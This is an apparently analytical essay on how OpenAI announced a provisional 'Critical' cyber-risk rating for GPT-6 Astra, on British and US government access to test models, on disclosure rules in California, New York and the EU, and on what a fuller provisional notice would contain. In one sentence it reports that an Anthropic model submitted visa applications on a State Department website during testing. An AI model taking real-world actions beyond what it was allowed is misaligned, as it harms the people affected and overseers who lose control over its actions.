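Anthropic had already given one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that he stressed AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The US official described the request as established policy for every new frontier model. If so, US reviewers presumably saw Astra before the British did, but neither government has said this in the published reports.

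The restriction did not last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Later reporting in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* supports this. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. He also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

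Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restored access. A similar request in August could have shut AISI out for most of the time Astra's rating was provisional.

The United States also has a voluntary review before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide which models the review should cover. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval.

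This process was barely in place when OpenAI published its notice. Officials had briefed selected companies that week, but Axios reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would examine the models. A full 30-day review before Astra's release on 3 September would have had to start by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion.

Outsiders can't judge the review because they can't read its rules. The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Safety advocates object to the secrecy. A Semafor columnist argues that the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, while conceding that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The columnist sees the review as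 a way to give the government a head start on new capabilities, some of which it would want to keep private for its own cyber operations.

The risk of helping attackers is a good argument for keeping test results and attack methods secret. It is a weaker argument for hiding how long a review lasts, who carries it out and what happens if the reviewers find a problem, because attackers would learn little from these. If the review exists mainly to inform the government, the public should not be very reassured to hear that a model has been through it.

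Private evaluators also depend on developers for access and sometimes for permission to publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside check is therefore more convincing when the evaluator states how much time it had, which version it tested and who could change its report.

### What the law requires before release

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Testing a model inside the company does not count as deployment, so this duty did not apply to Astra in early August. OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that it also publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches.

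Another part of the California law comes closer to covering provisional findings. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, so a provisional rating that lasts 25 days could begin and end between two of them. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, so the framework might not cover a finding that a model could help outside attackers.

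The California law forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully have invented the Astra finding to attract attention, though it was free to say nothing about Astra on 7 August.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to Astra's first rating. It largely follows California's law and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. A high test score isn't an incident, so a provisional finding alone would not trigger this requirement.

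Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training computation. Before a model's release, regulators can learn from this notice that a powerful model is coming, but not that the developer has found a dangerous capability in it. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also assess risks during development. They normally send a full report on a model to regulators, not the public, by the time they place it on the European market.

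US federal officials have focused on incidents too. On 9 October, a White House task force said AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications on a State Department website during testing. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement gave no penalties for companies that fail to comply. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* later described mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering, so the requirement was less settled than the statement suggests. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

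None of these rules required OpenAI to tell the public on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical. Britain has not introduced such a requirement either. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the AI Security Institute wants to help the industry develop good practice and is not seeking to impose requirements. For now, each developer decides what a provisional notice contains.

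### What a sound provisional notice contains

Nobody has written a reporting standard specifically for provisional AI ratings, but existing standards cover most of what one would need. If the SPIRIT and CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials were applied to AI, a developer would list which tests are finished and which remain, and state which results would change the rating. To follow the audit *Frontier Lag*, the developer would also report the conditions under which the model's capabilities were elicited.

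Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least report whether a model crossed preset performance thresholds, which they can do without revealing sensitive details. They contrast this with Meta's account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, a single sentence stating that Meta had not detected "a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

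An explanation of a provisional decision can also include a date for review. Under its rules for released models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on the most capable ones. A provisional rating changes faster, so it needs a much earlier date for the next report.

These standards suggest six items, which OpenAI's notice of 7 August covered unevenly:

| Item | What OpenAI provided | What it left out |
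|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The full definition of Critical | Which of the two alternatives Astra might meet |
| Tests finished and pending | A mention of internal tests and expert assessments, with more testing to come | Test names, whether Astra passed the preset scores, and elicitation conditions |
| Main doubts | The finding that it could not rule out Critical | Why the evidence was inconclusive and how likely a crossing was |
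| Restrictions | New security controls, monitoring and a pause on work that did not meet the controls | Which work had stopped and what this meant for the release |
| What would raise or lift the rating | Nothing | The results that would lead to either decision |
| Next report | Nothing | A date |

OpenAI explained the threshold and the restrictions well, but it explained poorly everything that would have let outsiders follow the evaluation as it continued. Some of the gaps arose because the company published within a day of reaching its conclusion. It could have filled them in its 18 August post, but that post also set no conditions for lifting the rating.

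A fuller notice can be short without revealing how to attack anything. An imaginary developer could announce on 3 March that it cannot rule out Critical because its new model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, though it has not found that the model can do this. It could add that the model passed the preset score on two of three automated tests, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt, but may have seen some of the answers in training. Experts will test the model on five hardened products by 24 March, and until then only 40 employees may use it, on computers without internet access.

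The developer would confirm the rating if the model broke into at least three of the five products. It would lift the rating if the model failed on all five and an outside laboratory agreed that the testing had been thorough. One or two successes would leave the rating in place while testing continued. The developer would also promise to report by 31 March even if the tests were unfinished. This promise would be easy to keep, and everyone would notice if the developer broke it.
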